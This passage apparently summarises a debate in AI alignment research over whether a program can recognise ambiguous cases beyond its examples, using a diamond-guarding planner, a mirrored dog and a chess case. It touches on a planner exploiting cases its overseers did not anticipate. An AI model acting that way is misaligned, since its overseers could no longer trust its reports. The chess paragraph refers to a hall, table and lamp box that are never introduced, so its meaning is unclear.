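The response acknowledges that it has no formal proof. It also doesn't claim that people could never find their own concepts in a model by studying it piece by piece.

One critic replied that the program can answer "ambiguous". A planner could then look for plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and ignore the strange cases. The response already addresses a similar idea, and argues that a program can't determine when to stop without information about what people care about. Another critic noticed that the argument begins with cases that have objective answers but ends with cases where the question's meaning is unclear. A program that works on the first kind needn't work on the second. A third thought that some cases beyond the examples are clearly safe to include, such as those that follow logically from the examples,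 so the process might stop long before it includes every case.

The critics have the stronger argument. The conclusion depends on the program always finding another case, which is a much bigger assumption as the remaining cases get stranger. The process could also add only one case each time and make little progress. But the mirrored dog is a serious problem for anyone who expects a program to recognise ambiguity unaided, because nothing about it would look ambiguous to someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules.

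Chess is a favourable case for the critics. The rules cover every history of the game, so the only ambiguity is which events in the hall belong to that history. An agent that gives no credit for doubtful events can still win by playing good moves at the original table, and it loses very little by leaving the lamp box unclassified.
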